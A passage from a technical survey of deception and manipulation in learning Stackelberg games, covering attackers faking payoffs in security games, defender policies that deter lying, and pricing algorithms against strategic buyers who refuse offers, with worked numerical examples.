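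The attacker can usually bring the defender there by claiming that its payoffs are the exact opposite of the defender's. In the example, the defender values the two targets equally, so the attacker claims to do the same. The defender then believes it is playing a zero-sum game, in which its best commitment is the maximin strategy. Gan and colleagues show that every optimal lie leads to this strategy if it gives every target some protection and none full protection. The attacker also attacks its true favourite target at the end, so it has no reason to drop the pretence once the defender has finished learning.

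Nguyen and Xu (2019) prove the same result in *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games*. One of their examples, in which the defender again has one guard, shows what changes when the maximin strategy leaves a target unguarded.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender's payoff if it stops the attack | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Defender's payoff if the attack succeeds | −3 | −2 | 0 |
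| Attacker's payoff if the attack succeeds | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Attacker's payoff if the defender stops it | −3 | −1 | −1 |
| Coverage against an honest attacker | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Coverage after the best lie | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

An honest attacker attacks target 3, and each side gets 1/3. After the best lie, target 3 is unguarded, so the attacker gets 1 and the defender gets 0. Claiming that the game is zero-sum is not quite enough, because an attacker with payoffs exactly opposite to the defender's would get 0 from target 3 and 1/3 from either of the others. It would therefore never attack target 3. To make the attack believable, the attacker also claims that target 3 is worth 1/3 to it.

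The attacker would do even better if the defender left target 1 unguarded, because an attack there would earn it 2. No faked responses can make the defender do this, because it would get −3 from that attack and can guarantee itself −1/3.

The result depends on the structure of security games. Nguyen and Xu give a counterexample in which two players choose between the opera and a basketball game and get nothing unless they choose the same one. The leader gets 2 and the follower 1 if both go to the opera, and the reverse if both go to the basketball game. Against an honest follower, the leader commits to the opera. If the follower pretends that the game is zero-sum, the leader goes to the opera one time in three, and the follower earns 4/3 by going to the basketball game. The follower does better by pretending that it will always go to the basketball game. The leader then goes there too, so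 the follower earns 2 and the leader gets 1, which is more than the leader's maximin value of 2/3.

### Which outcomes a lie can bring about

A follower in a general game therefore needs to know which outcomes it can bring about. In *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, the earliest paper in this line, Gan and colleagues assume a known, finite list of follower types. The follower can lie only by imitating a type on the list, so it can try each one in turn. Birmpas and colleagues instead let the follower pretend to have any payoffs.

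Let $x$ be a probability distribution over the leader's actions and $j$ a response. Birmpas and colleagues call the pair $(x,j)$ inducible if some false payoffs for the follower would make it a Stackelberg equilibrium. They prove that this is possible exactly when

$$u_L(x,j)\ \ge\ M=\max_{y}\min_{\ell}u_L(y,\ell),$$

where $u_L$ is the leader's expected payoff and $M$ is its maximin value when it may randomise.

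The follower cannot avoid this limit by lying. Whatever the leader believes about the follower, it knows that its own maximin strategy guarantees it at least $M$ against every response. If the leader believed that $(x,j)$ would give it less than $M$, it would play the maximin strategy instead.

The condition also makes the follower's problem easy to solve. For each response $j$, the follower solves the linear programme

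$$\max_x\ u_F(x,j)\quad\text{subject to}\quad u_L(x,j)\ge M,$$

where $u_F$ is its true expected payoff and $x$ must be a probability distribution. It then takes the best of the answers. A game with ten responses needs ten such programmes and one more to find $M$, all of which a computer solves quickly.

In Yu and Chen's two-by-two game, the follower's best lie leads to the same outcome it reached earlier through queries. The leader plays $a_1$ with probability $p=1/3$, and the follower responds with $b_1$ and earns 0.7. The follower earned almost 1 against a bandit learner, because a leader that plays one action at a time can guarantee itself only 0.2. A leader that can commit to a mixture can guarantee itself 0.233, so it is slightly better protected even when everything it learns is false.

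The follower can still earn many times its honest payoff by lying. Birmpas and colleagues give a game in which the leader earns 1 if it plays its first action and the follower gives its first response, and nothing otherwise. The first response earns the follower 1 if the leader plays its second action and nothing if the leader plays its first. The second response always earns the follower a small amount, say 0.1. An honest follower gives the first response as long as the leader plays its first action no more than 90 per cent of the time, so the leader chooses 90 per cent and the follower earns 0.1. If the follower claims that the second response is worth 0.99 to it, the leader can play its first action at most 1 per cent of the time if it wants the first response, and the follower earns 0.99. If the second response were truly worth less than 0.1, the follower would gain proportionally more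 by lying.

### Making the lie look like a real preference

The simplest way to show that the follower can achieve every outcome above the limit is to have it answer $x$ with $j$ and every other commitment with the response that is worst for the leader. Follower's Best Manipulation uses the same punishments against a bandit learner. But a leader that randomises could detect this plan by trying commitments very close to $x$. If $j$ were really the follower's only best response at $x$, it would also be the best response to every commitment close enough to $x$, so switching to punishment at the slightest change would reveal that the follower was faking its responses.

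A more careful follower could respond with $j$ wherever that would give the leader no more than it gets at $x$, and punish the leader only at the remaining commitments. Each response then has a single region with straight edges, as real preferences require. Even so, a leader can sometimes detect the lie. In an example with three actions and three responses, the follower appears indifferent among all three responses at the commitment $(1/2, 1/4, 1/4)$. At $(1/2, 0, 1/2)$ it appears indifferent between responses 1 and 3 and likes response 2 less. The first commitment is the midpoint between the second and $(1/2, 1/2, 0)$. Since expected payoffs change at a constant rate along a line, response 2 would have to be strictly best at $(1/2, 1/2, 0)$. But the faked behaviour shows a tie between responses 1 and 2 there, which no payoffs could produce.

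Birmpas and colleagues avoid such contradictions by constructing the payoffs first and letting the behaviour follow from them. The follower chooses a set $S$ of responses to use as punishments. Let $k$ be the response in $S$ that is worst for the leader at $x$. For any commitment $y$, the follower claims the payoffs

$$\tilde u_F(y,\ell)=-u_L(y,\ell)\quad\text{for }\ell\text{ in }S,$$

$$\tilde u_F(y,j)=-u_L(y,k)+\alpha\,[\,u_L(x,j)-u_L(y,j)\,],$$

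with a positive constant $\alpha$. It also claims that every response outside this group is always worse than $k$, so it never has to use one.

At $x$, the bracket is zero, so $j$ ties with $k$ and is a best response. Elsewhere, the follower can prefer $j$ to $k$ only if the bracket is not negative, so the leader gets no more from $j$ than it got at $x$. When the follower prefers a response from $S$, it is the one that hurts the leader most. Even so, there could be a commitment at which this punishment leaves the leader better off than at $x$. The hard part of the proof shows that the follower can always choose $S$ and $\alpha$ so that no such commitment exists, provided the leader gets at least $M$ at $x$. The proof also gives a fast way to compute $S$ and $\alpha$.

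In the two-by-two game, $S$ contains only $b_2$, and $\alpha=1$ works. The follower claims to prefer $b_2$ by about 0.067 after $a_1$, and $b_1$ by about 0.033 after $a_2$. A real follower with these payoffs would switch from $b_1$ to $b_2$ at $p=1/3$. The leader can query the follower any number of times, or even ask for its payoffs directly, and all the answers will agree.

At $p=1/3$ the leader is indifferent between facing $b_1$ and $b_2$, so the follower may prefer a lie that breaks the tie. If the follower moves the switch to $p=0.34$, the leader strictly prefers to face $b_1$, and the follower still earns 0.694. Birmpas and colleagues prove that a follower can make the equilibrium unique with an arbitrarily small loss of reward, as long as the leader has a single best action against each response.

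The leader can still be suspicious if it has other information about the follower or finds it odd that an attacker's values mirror its own so exactly. The follower also has to know the leader's payoffs to construct the lie, although Chen and colleagues later showed that it can learn enough about them from the leader's commitments.

### Committing to a policy

The attacker's lie works because the defender always plays the best strategy against the attacker it believes it faces. The defender can use what it learns differently. In the one-guard game, suppose it finds that an even split would be optimal but covers B with probability 0.49 instead of 0.5. An attacker that really valued the targets equally would now attack B, so the liar must also attack B to keep up its pretence. It then earns 0.51, less than the 0.75 it would have earned by being honest.

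The liar could instead attack A and earn 3/2, but this would reveal that its earlier responses were false. Gan, Guo and colleagues assume that the attacker always behaves like the type it has imitated. In practice, the defender therefore also needs a way to respond when the attacker stops imitating that type, such as covering A more heavily again.

The defender also has to be selective about when it reduces the coverage of B. If it took off 0.01 regardless of what it learned, an honest attacker would face coverage (0.75, 0.24) and attack B, where it would earn 0.76 instead of 0.75. The defender's payoff would then be −0.76 instead of −0.25. A dishonest attacker could exaggerate the value of A until the defender left B unguarded.

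Gan, Guo and colleagues therefore let the defender commit to a policy, an idea that the paper on imitative deception had proposed for general games. A policy $\pi$ assigns an outcome to each type $\theta$ the defender might believe it faces. The outcome consists of a coverage and a target that a real attacker of that type would be willing to attack under that coverage. If such an attacker is indifferent between targets, the defender can steer it to one of them by covering that target very slightly less. The attacker knows the policy, either because the defender has announced it or from long experience. The defender is again the leader, but in a larger game where it chooses a policy and the attacker responds by choosing which type to imitate.

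In the one-guard game, suppose there are only two possible types, the true one and the one that values both targets equally. The defender can use this policy:

- if the attacker seems to value A at 3, cover the targets with probabilities (3/4, 1/4) and let it attack A;
- if it seems to value them equally, cover them with probabilities (1/2, 1/2) and steer it to B.

An attacker that values A at 3 earns 3/4 by being honest and 1/2 by lying. One that values the targets equally earns 1/2 by being honest and 1/4 by lying. Neither has a reason to lie, and the defender does as well against each as it would if lying were impossible.

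### Measuring and computing a policy

The defender's worst-case payoff is a poor way to compare policies. If the attacker really does have payoffs opposite to the defender's, no policy can give the defender more than its maximin value. By this measure, simply believing every lie is already as good as anything else. Gan, Guo and colleagues use a ratio instead. They shift all payoffs so that none is negative, and define the efficiency of a policy against type $\theta$ as

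$$\text{EoP}_\theta(\pi)=\frac{\text{the defender's payoff when type }\theta\text{ imitates whichever type suits it best}}{\text{the defender's payoff if type }\theta\text{ were honest}}.$$

The policy's overall efficiency is the lowest of these ratios over all possible types. It lies between 0 and 1, and a value of 1 means that the defender loses nothing to manipulation.

In the one-guard game, adding 1 to the defender's payoffs makes them non-negative. A defender that ignores manipulation then gets 1/2 from the true attacker instead of 3/4, so its efficiency is 2/3. The policy above has an efficiency of 1. These ratios depend on the shift. If the defender added 11 instead of 1, the same loss of 1/4 would give an efficiency of 0.98. Efficiency is therefore better for comparing policies within one game than for judging how serious the losses are.

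For a finite list of types, the paper gives an algorithm that decides whether any policy reaches a given efficiency $\xi$.

1. Work out the defender's best coverage and payoff against each type if it were honest, and sort the types from the most to the least favourable for the defender.
2. Go through the types in this order. For each target, find the lowest coverage that meets two conditions. An attack there must leave the defender with at least the share $\xi$ of its honest payoff, and no type earlier in the order may gain by pretending to be this one and attacking there.
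3. Find the target that the current type would attack at those coverages, and make it the target in the policy. Set the coverage of each target to the level from step 2 or to its honest level, whichever is lower.
4. Calculate the efficiency of the finished policy. If it is below $\xi$, no policy reaches $\xi$.

With $\xi=1$, the algorithm finds the policy above. For the type that values both targets equally, it requires coverage of 3/4 at A, because the attacker that values A at 3 would lie if coverage there were any lower. It requires only 1/2 at B. The equal-values type prefers B at those coverage levels, so the policy steers it to B.

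The defender finds the highest possible efficiency by binary search over $\xi$. Gan and colleagues prove that the algorithm is always correct and runs in time polynomial in the numbers of guards, targets and types. The policy it produces gives every type a reason to be honest, so the defender learns which type it faces.

In general Stackelberg games, the same problem is NP-hard. The proof turns vertex cover, the problem of deciding whether $k$ points in a network can be chosen so that every link has a chosen point at one end or both, into a game. The leader can assign one point to each of $k$ follower types, and its policy reaches an efficiency of 1 only if those points touch every link. Security games avoid this difficulty because the players' payoffs always move in opposite directions as the coverage of the attacked target changes.

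### How much the defender must know beforehand

The defence works so well in the example because the defender knows that only two types are possible. Suppose a third type values A at 2 and B at 1. The defender can induce it to attack A only if A's coverage is at most 2/3, since otherwise B would be the better target. The attacker that values A at 3 can then imitate this third type and attack A at the same coverage. Steering the third type to B would be worse, because the defender would get only half of its honest payoff there. The best efficiency falls from 1 to 8/9.

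If the attacker may have any values for the two targets, learning from it no longer helps the defender. For any policy, let $s_A$ be the lowest coverage of A at which the policy allows some type to attack A, and let $s_B$ be the same for B. Every attacker will choose one of these two offers. Some type is indifferent between them, and the policy must assign a coverage to that type too. Suppose the policy has it attack A. Then A's coverage is at least $s_A$, and B's must be at least $s_B$, or this type would rather attack B. The same holds with the targets reversed. One guard can provide both only if $s_A+s_B\le 1$. But then the defender could have used the coverage $(s_A,s_B)$ from the start, without asking any questions, and every attacker would have made the same choice. The even split is the best such coverage by the efficiency measure, with an efficiency of 1/2.

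This argument covers policies without further randomisation. For an unlimited or unknown set of types, Gan, Guo and colleagues suggest a randomised heuristic. The defender plays the coverage it has learned is optimal, then randomly picks which of the tied targets to steer the attacker to. The probability of each target is proportional to $e^{\varphi u_d}$, where $u_d$ is the defender's payoff from an attack there and $\varphi$ sets how strongly the defender favours targets with higher payoffs. The choice doesn't matter to an honest attacker, which is indifferent between the tied targets, but it matters a great deal to an attacker that is lying.

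In the one-guard game, this policy helps the defender only a little. When $\varphi=10$ and the attacker can tell any lie, its best one is to claim that A is worth about 1.3. It then earns about 1.15, compared with 1.5 when the defender ignores manipulation. The defender's payoff improves from −0.50 to about −0.46.

### Simulated games

Gan, Guo and colleagues tested their policies on security games, most of them with 100 possible attacker types. One set had 50 targets and 10 guards. The researchers drew the payoffs at random, shifted them towards a zero-sum game by varying amounts, and averaged each result over at least 50 runs. In these games, a defender that ignored manipulation did almost as well as one with the best policy, and they call the loss "very marginal".

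The next experiment added a zero-sum type, whose payoffs are exactly opposite to the defender's, to each list. Every type now had an incentive to imitate the zero-sum type, and the efficiency of a defender that ignored manipulation dropped sharply. The best policy's efficiency was still very high, sometimes close to 1, and the randomised heuristic's was usually between the two.

The difference comes from which lies the attacker can tell. A random list of 100 attacker types is unlikely to include one that the attacker could imitate to push a defender of 50 targets close to its maximin strategy. Whether manipulation matters in practice therefore depends on whether the defender can rule out an attacker that wants to do as much damage as possible. Gan, Guo and colleagues think such an attacker is a very natural possibility in security. A ranger who knows that poachers want either ivory or skins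 may be able to rule it out, but an airport facing terrorists probably can't.

Nguyen and Xu studied attackers with a different kind of limit, who can shift their claimed payoffs only within certain intervals or lie about only a certain number of targets. If the limits still allow the zero-sum lie, it remains the best one. Otherwise, the attacker can find its best lie with standard optimisation software. Unlike with the random lists of types, the defender lost a significant amount in their simulations even without a zero-sum type added by hand.

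## A seller learning a price from a returning buyer

The work on security games does not account for what the attacker loses by lying while the defender is still learning. But a buyer that refuses a good offer loses a bargain in that round. Whether refusing is worthwhile depends on how much the buyer cares about later prices, and a seller can exploit this.

*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) takes its problem from online advertising. Websites sell advertising space through automated auctions, many of which attract only one bidder. With no rival bids, the seller's income depends on its minimum price, so the auction amounts to a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The same advertiser may receive thousands of these offers a day.

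In the simplest version, the buyer values the good at a fixed $v$ between 0 and 1. In each round, the seller posts a price $p_t$ and the buyer accepts or refuses. A sale gives the seller $p_t$ and the buyer $v-p_t$, and a refusal gives both nothing. The seller doesn't know $v$, but the buyer knows the seller's algorithm. The buyer also knows the seller's rewards, because they are the prices it pays.

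### Refusing good offers

Suppose the good is worth 0.8 to the buyer and the seller chooses between two prices.

| Seller's price | Buyer's response | Seller's reward | Buyer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | accept | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | refuse | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | accept | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | refuse | 0 | 0 |

A best-responding buyer accepts both 0.2 and 0.6, so a no-regret seller settles on 0.6. If the buyer refuses 0.6 and accepts 0.2, the seller settles on 0.2 instead. Suppose the seller tries 0.6 in 200 of 10,000 rounds and charges this buyer 0.2 in the rest. The seller earns 1,960, which is 40 less than if it had always charged this buyer 0.2, and 4,040 less than if it had always charged a best-responding buyer 0.6. The buyer earns 5,880, compared with the 2,000 it would have earned by best-responding.

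Follower's Best Manipulation also applies here, and the game suits the follower unusually well because the buyer can reduce the revenue from any price to zero by refusing it. Every price above zero therefore passes the algorithm's check, so the buyer can aim for the lowest one on the seller's list. Amin and colleagues call the no-regret guarantee "fairly useless" in this setting. They instead measure the seller by strategic regret, a form of Stackelberg regret for pricing, which compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from a truthful buyer.

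### Why a patient buyer can't be beaten

Amin and colleagues let the buyer discount the future. The buyer values a reward in round $t$ at $\gamma^{t-1}$ times its face value, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1, while the seller values all rounds equally. They argue that this fits advertising, since an advertiser promoting a new film has little use for ad space long after the release. The sum of the buyer's discount weights, $T_\gamma$, measures how far ahead the buyer looks. In a long game, $T_\gamma$ is about $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 rounds for $\gamma=0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma=0.99$.

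If the buyer doesn't discount the future, every pricing algorithm has strategic regret that grows in proportion to $T$ for some buyer. Two possible buyers, with values of 1 and ½, are enough to show this. Let $q$ be the share of rounds in which the ½-buyer buys when it plays optimally.

- The ½-buyer never needs to accept an overall loss, so it pays at most $qT/2$ in total. The seller wanted $T/2$ from it and falls short by at least $(1-q)T/2$.
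- The 1-buyer can copy the ½-buyer's every response. It gains an extra ½ from each purchase, so it can secure a surplus of at least $qT/2$. The seller wanted $T$ from it and falls short by at least that surplus.

Whatever $q$ is, one of the two shortfalls is at least $T/4$. The seller can't both sell often to low-value buyers and charge high-value buyers a lot, because a high-value buyer can always act like a low-value one. Amin and colleagues prove a version for any pattern of discounting, with worst-case regret of at least $T_\gamma/12$. Without discounting, $T_\gamma$ equals $T$.

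### A price that only falls

For a buyer that does discount, they propose a simple algorithm called Monotone. The seller starts at a price of 1, multiplies the price by a constant $\beta$ just below 1 after each refusal, and never raises it. Once the buyer has started to accept, it has no reason to stop, so its only decision is how long to wait before accepting. With $\beta=\sqrt T/(1+\sqrt T)$, which the seller can choose without knowing $\gamma$, the seller's regret is at most of order $T_\gamma\sqrt T$.

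A truthful buyer with a value of 0.8 who faces a fixed price of 0.8 for a million rounds would pay 800,000 in total.

| Buyer's discount factor | Rounds refused | Price from then on | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 233 | 0.79 | 792,000 |
| 0.99 | 318 | 0.73 | 727,000 |
| 0.999 | 916 | 0.40 | 400,000 |
| 1 (no discounting) | 7,128 | 0.0008 | 800 |

The impatient buyer starts buying almost as soon as the price falls below its value, while the buyer that doesn't discount waits through less than 1 per cent of the game and then gets the good almost free for the rest of it.

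Amin and colleagues have a second algorithm, Phased, for a buyer whose value changes from round to round. It runs in phases, each twice as long as the one before. In each phase, the seller first tries each price a set number of times, then charges the most profitable one for the rest. Nothing the buyer does in the second part affects any later price, so it responds honestly there. During the trials, the buyer would have to reject many good offers before it gained from lying. The trials therefore discourage lying as well as making the seller's estimates accurate.

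*Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) shows that no algorithm in a broad family that includes Monotone can achieve regret below order $\sqrt T$. The paper also presents an algorithm designed to deter the buyer from refusing prices below the buyer's value. Its regret is within a factor of order $\log T$ of the lower bound.

### Reacting late

*Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) turns the idea behind Phased into a general defence by making the leader slow to react. The follower knows the leader's payoffs and algorithm, and discounts future payoffs by a factor of $\gamma$ per round. The leader commits to waiting $D$ rounds before using each response.

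Suppose that in round $t$ the follower gives a response that earns it $x$ less than its best response would. In discounted terms, it loses $\gamma^t x$. The leader's next $D-1$ actions are the same either way, so the follower can gain nothing from them. From round $t+D$ on, the most it can gain is 1 per round, since all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The total gain is therefore at most

$$\sum_{s=t+D}^{\infty}\gamma^s=\frac{\gamma^{t+D}}{1-\gamma}.$$

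Dividing by $\gamma^t$ shows that the sacrifice can pay only if

$$x\le\frac{\gamma^D}{1-\gamma}.$$

In the two-by-two game, the follower sacrifices 0.05 each time it punishes $a_1$. To deter this punishment, the leader needs a delay long enough to bring the right-hand side below 0.05. The table also gives the delay for a sacrifice of 0.01.

| Discount factor | Delay if punishing costs 0.05 | Delay if it costs 0.01 |
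|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 51 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 757 | 917 |
| 0.999 | 9,899 | 11,508 |
| 1 | none suffices | none suffices |

These delays are conservative because the bound assumes that a single response could change the follower's reward from 0 to 1 in every later round. In this game, manipulation gains the follower at most 0.9 per round, but using that figure reduces the first two delays only to 50 and 746.

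In a game of 10,000 rounds, a leader could use the delay by playing $a_2$ 1,000 times and then $a_1$ 1,000 times, recording its rewards. It would then play $a_1$ for another 757 rounds without recording, and settle on whichever action had the higher average recorded reward. A follower with a discount factor of 0.99 or less best-responds throughout, so the leader measures about 0.3 for $a_1$ and 0.2 for $a_2$ and stays with $a_1$. The leader earns about 2,900, compared with at most 2,000 against the manipulating follower. But a follower that doesn't discount would still punish all 1,000 recorded trials of $a_1$, losing 50 and then gaining about 6,500.

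The leader also has to let the follower know that it reacts slowly. A follower that expected a quick reaction might punish anyway, and the leader would learn the wrong rewards.

### Batches

The simplest way to add a delay to an existing algorithm is to run $D$ separate copies of it in turn, so that each copy acts once every $D$ rounds and uses only its own results. This can waste a lot of information and multiply the regret by $D$.

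Haghtalab and colleagues get better results by letting the leader act in batches. The leader plans a batch of actions in advance and looks at the responses only once the batch is over. Batching alone doesn't guarantee a delay, because a response in the last round of a batch can change the leader's action in the next round. The leader can fix this by running two copies of the algorithm, one for the odd batches and one for the even ones. A response in batch one then has no effect until batch three, at least a full batch later. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that using two copies at most doubles the regret.

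### Why near-best responses still matter

A delay limits how much the follower will sacrifice in a round, but it may still make smaller sacrifices, which can hurt the leader badly. In Yu and Chen's game about accidental errors, the follower gives up only 0.01 by choosing the response to $a_2$ that leaves the leader with nothing. With a delay of 51 rounds and a discount factor of 0.9, that sacrifice could still be worthwhile for the follower.

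A longer delay would solve the problem in that game. But if the leader chooses from a continuous range, such as prices, some of its actions will always leave the follower almost indifferent. The learning algorithm must therefore tolerate responses that are only nearly best.

A buyer that will sacrifice at most $\varepsilon$ may refuse a price up to $\varepsilon$ below its value $v$ or accept one up to $\varepsilon$ above it. If it refuses a price $p$, the seller can conclude only that $v\le p+\varepsilon$, and if it accepts, only that $v\ge p-\varepsilon$. Haghtalab and colleagues use these bounds in a cautious binary search for $v$.

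1. The seller keeps an interval that contains $v$, at first from 0 to 1, and offers the price in the middle.
2. It discards the half that the response rules out, except for a margin of $\varepsilon$, which it sets to a quarter of the interval's width.
3. It then charges a low price that the buyer is sure to accept for about $T_\gamma\ln(T_\gamma/\varepsilon)$ rounds, which provides the delay, and returns to step 1.

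Each test shrinks the interval by a quarter, so a seller needs about 49 tests to find $v$ to within a millionth. The waiting periods get longer as the margin shrinks, but they cost less because the safe price moves closer to $v$. By a rough calculation, the seller loses about 200 over a million rounds against a buyer with a value of 0.8 and a discount factor of 0.9, compared with 8,000 under Monotone. The seller needs to know the discount factor or an upper limit for it.

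The regret of this search is at most of order $\log T+T_\gamma\log T_\gamma$. The best earlier bound, from Alexey Drutsa's algorithm, was of order $T_\gamma\log T_\gamma\log\log T$, which is lower for very impatient buyers and higher for patient ones. If the buyer's value varies from round to round, Haghtalab and colleagues obtain regret of order $\sqrt T+T_\gamma$, up to logarithmic factors. In this bound and the first one, the buyer's patience adds a separate term instead of multiplying the term that grows with $T$.

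### Offering a menu

*The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing* (Zuo, 2026) removes the dependence on $T$ by letting the seller offer two options at once, such as a full and a reduced service. Suppose the seller knows that $v$ lies between 0.375 and 1. It charges about 0.57 for the whole good, or about 0.14 for a 37.5 per cent chance of getting it. A buyer does better with the first option if its value is above the midpoint, 0.6875, and with the second if its value is below. The seller repeats the menu long enough to make a false choice unprofitable, and permanently stops selling if the buyer switches options during that time.

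With a menu, unlike a single price, the seller still earns something from a buyer that turns down the expensive option. Zuo proves that the regret is at most of order $T_\gamma$, so for a given discount factor it stays bounded however long the game lasts. The lower bound is of the same order even when the seller may use menus, so no algorithm can do much better.

### The same defence for a security defender

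Haghtalab and colleagues also apply delay to security games. They first show that the defender can look for the coverage that makes the attacker's best option as bad as possible, instead of mapping the region of coverages in which the attacker prefers each target. This works because that coverage is also best for the defender, provided that no guards protect targets the attacker wouldn't attack anyway.

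When the defender has a single guard, the algorithm starts with no coverage secured for any target. At each step, the defender divides the unsecured coverage equally among the targets and waits for an attack. The attacked target evidently needed at least its current coverage, so the defender secures that amount for it. In the earlier game with targets A and B, where the attacker values A at 3 and B at 1, the defender first tries an even split. The attacker hits A, so the defender secures half of the guard's time for A. Splitting the other half equally gives (3/4, 1/4). If the attacker hits A again, the defender tries (7/8, 1/8) and the attacker switches to B. Later steps then bring the coverage back towards the correct split of (3/4, 1/4).

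To make the defender believe that the attacker values the targets equally, the attacker would have to hit B when A's coverage is barely above one half. It would then earn about 0.5 instead of 1.5, a loss of one third when rewards are scaled from 0 to 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, a delay of 33 rounds is enough to deter this. When coverage is close to (3/4, 1/4), the attacker loses almost nothing by lying, but its lies also move the defender's estimate only slightly.

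The search's query count grows roughly in proportion to the number of targets $n$, whereas the best earlier method needed on the order of $n^3$ queries. Against a discounting attacker, the regret is of order $n(\log T+T_\gamma)$, up to logarithmic factors. This defender doesn't need a list of possible attacker types, unlike the defender that commits to a policy, but the attacker must be impatient.

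### A seller that can't keep its word

All these sellers announce an algorithm and stick to it. A seller that can't commit will use what it has learned as soon as doing so is profitable, and a buyer that expects this has more reason to refuse. *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication* (Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2025) describes an equilibrium without commitment in which the seller gives the good away in every round. It exists in an endless game where every buyer plans ahead, both sides have a discount factor of at least one half, and values can be as low as zero.

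Patel and colleagues then suppose that some buyers are naive and accept any price up to their value. With these buyers present, the equilibrium with free goods disappears. In a natural family of other equilibria, the seller earns at least a fixed fraction of what it could earn with commitment, even if naive buyers are very rare.

When a game has only two rounds and almost all buyers plan ahead, adding a few naive buyers lowers the seller's revenue, even though naive buyers never manipulate. A refusal is then more likely to come from a naive buyer with a low value, so the other buyers can bluff more convincingly. Similarly, the monopolist in Kreps and Wilson's model benefits from a small chance that it enjoys fighting entrants.

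### Learning from a follower that doesn't discount

In *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) ask whether a leader can gain from learning when the follower cares about later rounds as much as the leader does. The follower's private type stays the same throughout, and the leader knows how likely each possible type is. The leader commits in advance to a plan that sets its strategy in each round based on all the follower's earlier responses. The follower knows the plan and chooses the sequence of responses with the highest total reward.

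In ordinary pricing, the seller can't gain by changing the price between rounds. The best plan is to charge, in every round, the price that would earn the most in a single round given the buyer's likely values. This is because any plan with changing prices can be replaced by a single sale with the same average revenue. The seller asks the buyer's value, works out how a buyer with that value would have played the whole game, and carries out one randomly chosen round of it. The buyer has no reason to lie. Since the best single sale is a fixed price, no changing plan can earn more per round than that price. *Optimal Pricing in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions* (2018) finds that this holds only when both sides discount equally. If either is more patient, the seller can gain by changing its prices.

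A small change to the game also makes learning useful. In one of Albert and colleagues' examples, the buyer's value is 8, 35 or 96 with equal probability, and the seller may charge only 22, 40 or 61. The seller may also randomise among these prices, in which case the buyer sees the probabilities and responds to the average price. The best fixed strategy has an average price of 35 and earns 23.3 a round. With two rounds, the seller does better by charging 61 first, then keeping that price if the buyer accepts or lowering the average price to 35 if it refuses. A buyer with a value of 96 gains 70 in total by accepting 61 twice, but only 61 by refusing once to get the lower price, so it accepts. The seller's revenue rises to 26.2 a round.

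The gain can be much larger when different types want different things from the leader. In another example, each of two equally likely types has a favourite response, and the leader earns 1 if its action matches that response and 0 otherwise. A fixed strategy earns the leader 0.5 a round. The follower gets 0.5 from its favourite response when the leader matches it, 1 when the leader doesn't, and nothing from the other response. If the leader always copies the follower's last response, a follower that gives its other response loses 0.5 now and gains at most 0.5 in the next round. Giving its favourite response is therefore always among the follower's best choices, and the leader earns nearly 1 a round. The paper's plan instead switches permanently after one particular response. This is a flaw, because in a game of three or more rounds one type could give its other response once and benefit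 from the mismatch in every later round.

Albert and colleagues find the best plan for a given game by solving a mixed-integer linear programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The solution specifies the leader's strategy after every possible history, under the constraint that each type's intended responses are the best it can do over the whole game. The number of histories grows exponentially with the number of rounds, so they could solve only short games exactly. The leader's average rewards per round were as follows.

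| Game | One round | Several rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken, with a normal and an aggressive follower | 0.167 | 0.611 (five rounds) |
| Security, with two targets and one guard | 0.5 | 0.588 (five rounds) |
| Random games with ten actions, five responses and two types | 0.90 | 0.96 (four rounds) |

Learning accounts for only part of these gains. A leader that can commit to a plan can also reward the follower later for cooperating now, which would help the leader even if it already knew the follower's type. Albert and colleagues say their experiments can't separate the two effects.

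They do prove that learning alone can help in many games. Suppose that under the best fixed strategy, a group of types gives responses that no other type gives, and that the leader would prefer a different strategy against that group. The leader can play the fixed strategy in every round except the last, then switch only if the follower has responded like a member of the group until then. A follower outside the group would have to give responses that are worse for it throughout the game to influence a single round, so in a long enough game it has no reason to pretend. This is an extreme form of delay, and it works without discounting because the leader uses what it has learned only once. For the same reason, this plan gains very little per round in a long game.

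In games with random follower payoffs, the probability that no such group exists falls in inverse proportion to the number of types. In simulated games with five actions and five responses, the condition held in 40 per cent of games with two types and 71 per cent of games with five. The condition fails in ordinary pricing because, at the best fixed price, some type of buyer is indifferent between accepting and refusing, so its possible responses overlap with those of every other type.

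This is consistent with the result that a seller's regret is linear against a patient buyer, because the two results use different benchmarks. Amin and colleagues compare the seller with one that knows the buyer's value, and consider the worst case. Albert and colleagues compare the leader with one that knows only how likely each type is and never adapts, and they average over the types. In the example with three prices, a seller that knew the buyer's value would earn nothing from the lowest type, 35 from the middle one and 61 from the highest, an average of 32 a round. Learning raises the seller's revenue from 23.3 to 26.2, which is still 5.8 below that average in every round.

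## An incentive designer facing a follower with a limited budget for manipulation

Haghtalab and colleagues rely on discounting to limit manipulation, since a follower that discounts cares less about later gains. Other followers care about the future but have a limited budget for manipulation. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) works out how much such a follower can hurt a learning leader as the follower's budget grows.

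The incentive designer and the follower play a reverse Stackelberg game, in which the leader (the designer) announces how it will react before the follower acts. In an example from *Harnessing Information in Incentive Design* (Velicheti, Bose and Başar, 2025), an insurer offers a discount to policyholders who follow certain rules. The policyholder knows its own circumstances better than the insurer does, so the insurer has to learn which incentive works.

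### The incentive rule

The leader chooses a number $u$ and the follower a number $v$. The follower's type $\zeta$ is a number that the follower knows and the leader doesn't. Each player wants to keep its own cost low:

$$c_L=(\zeta-u-v)^2+2u^2+\beta v^2,\qquad c_F=(\zeta-u-v)^2+v^2.$$

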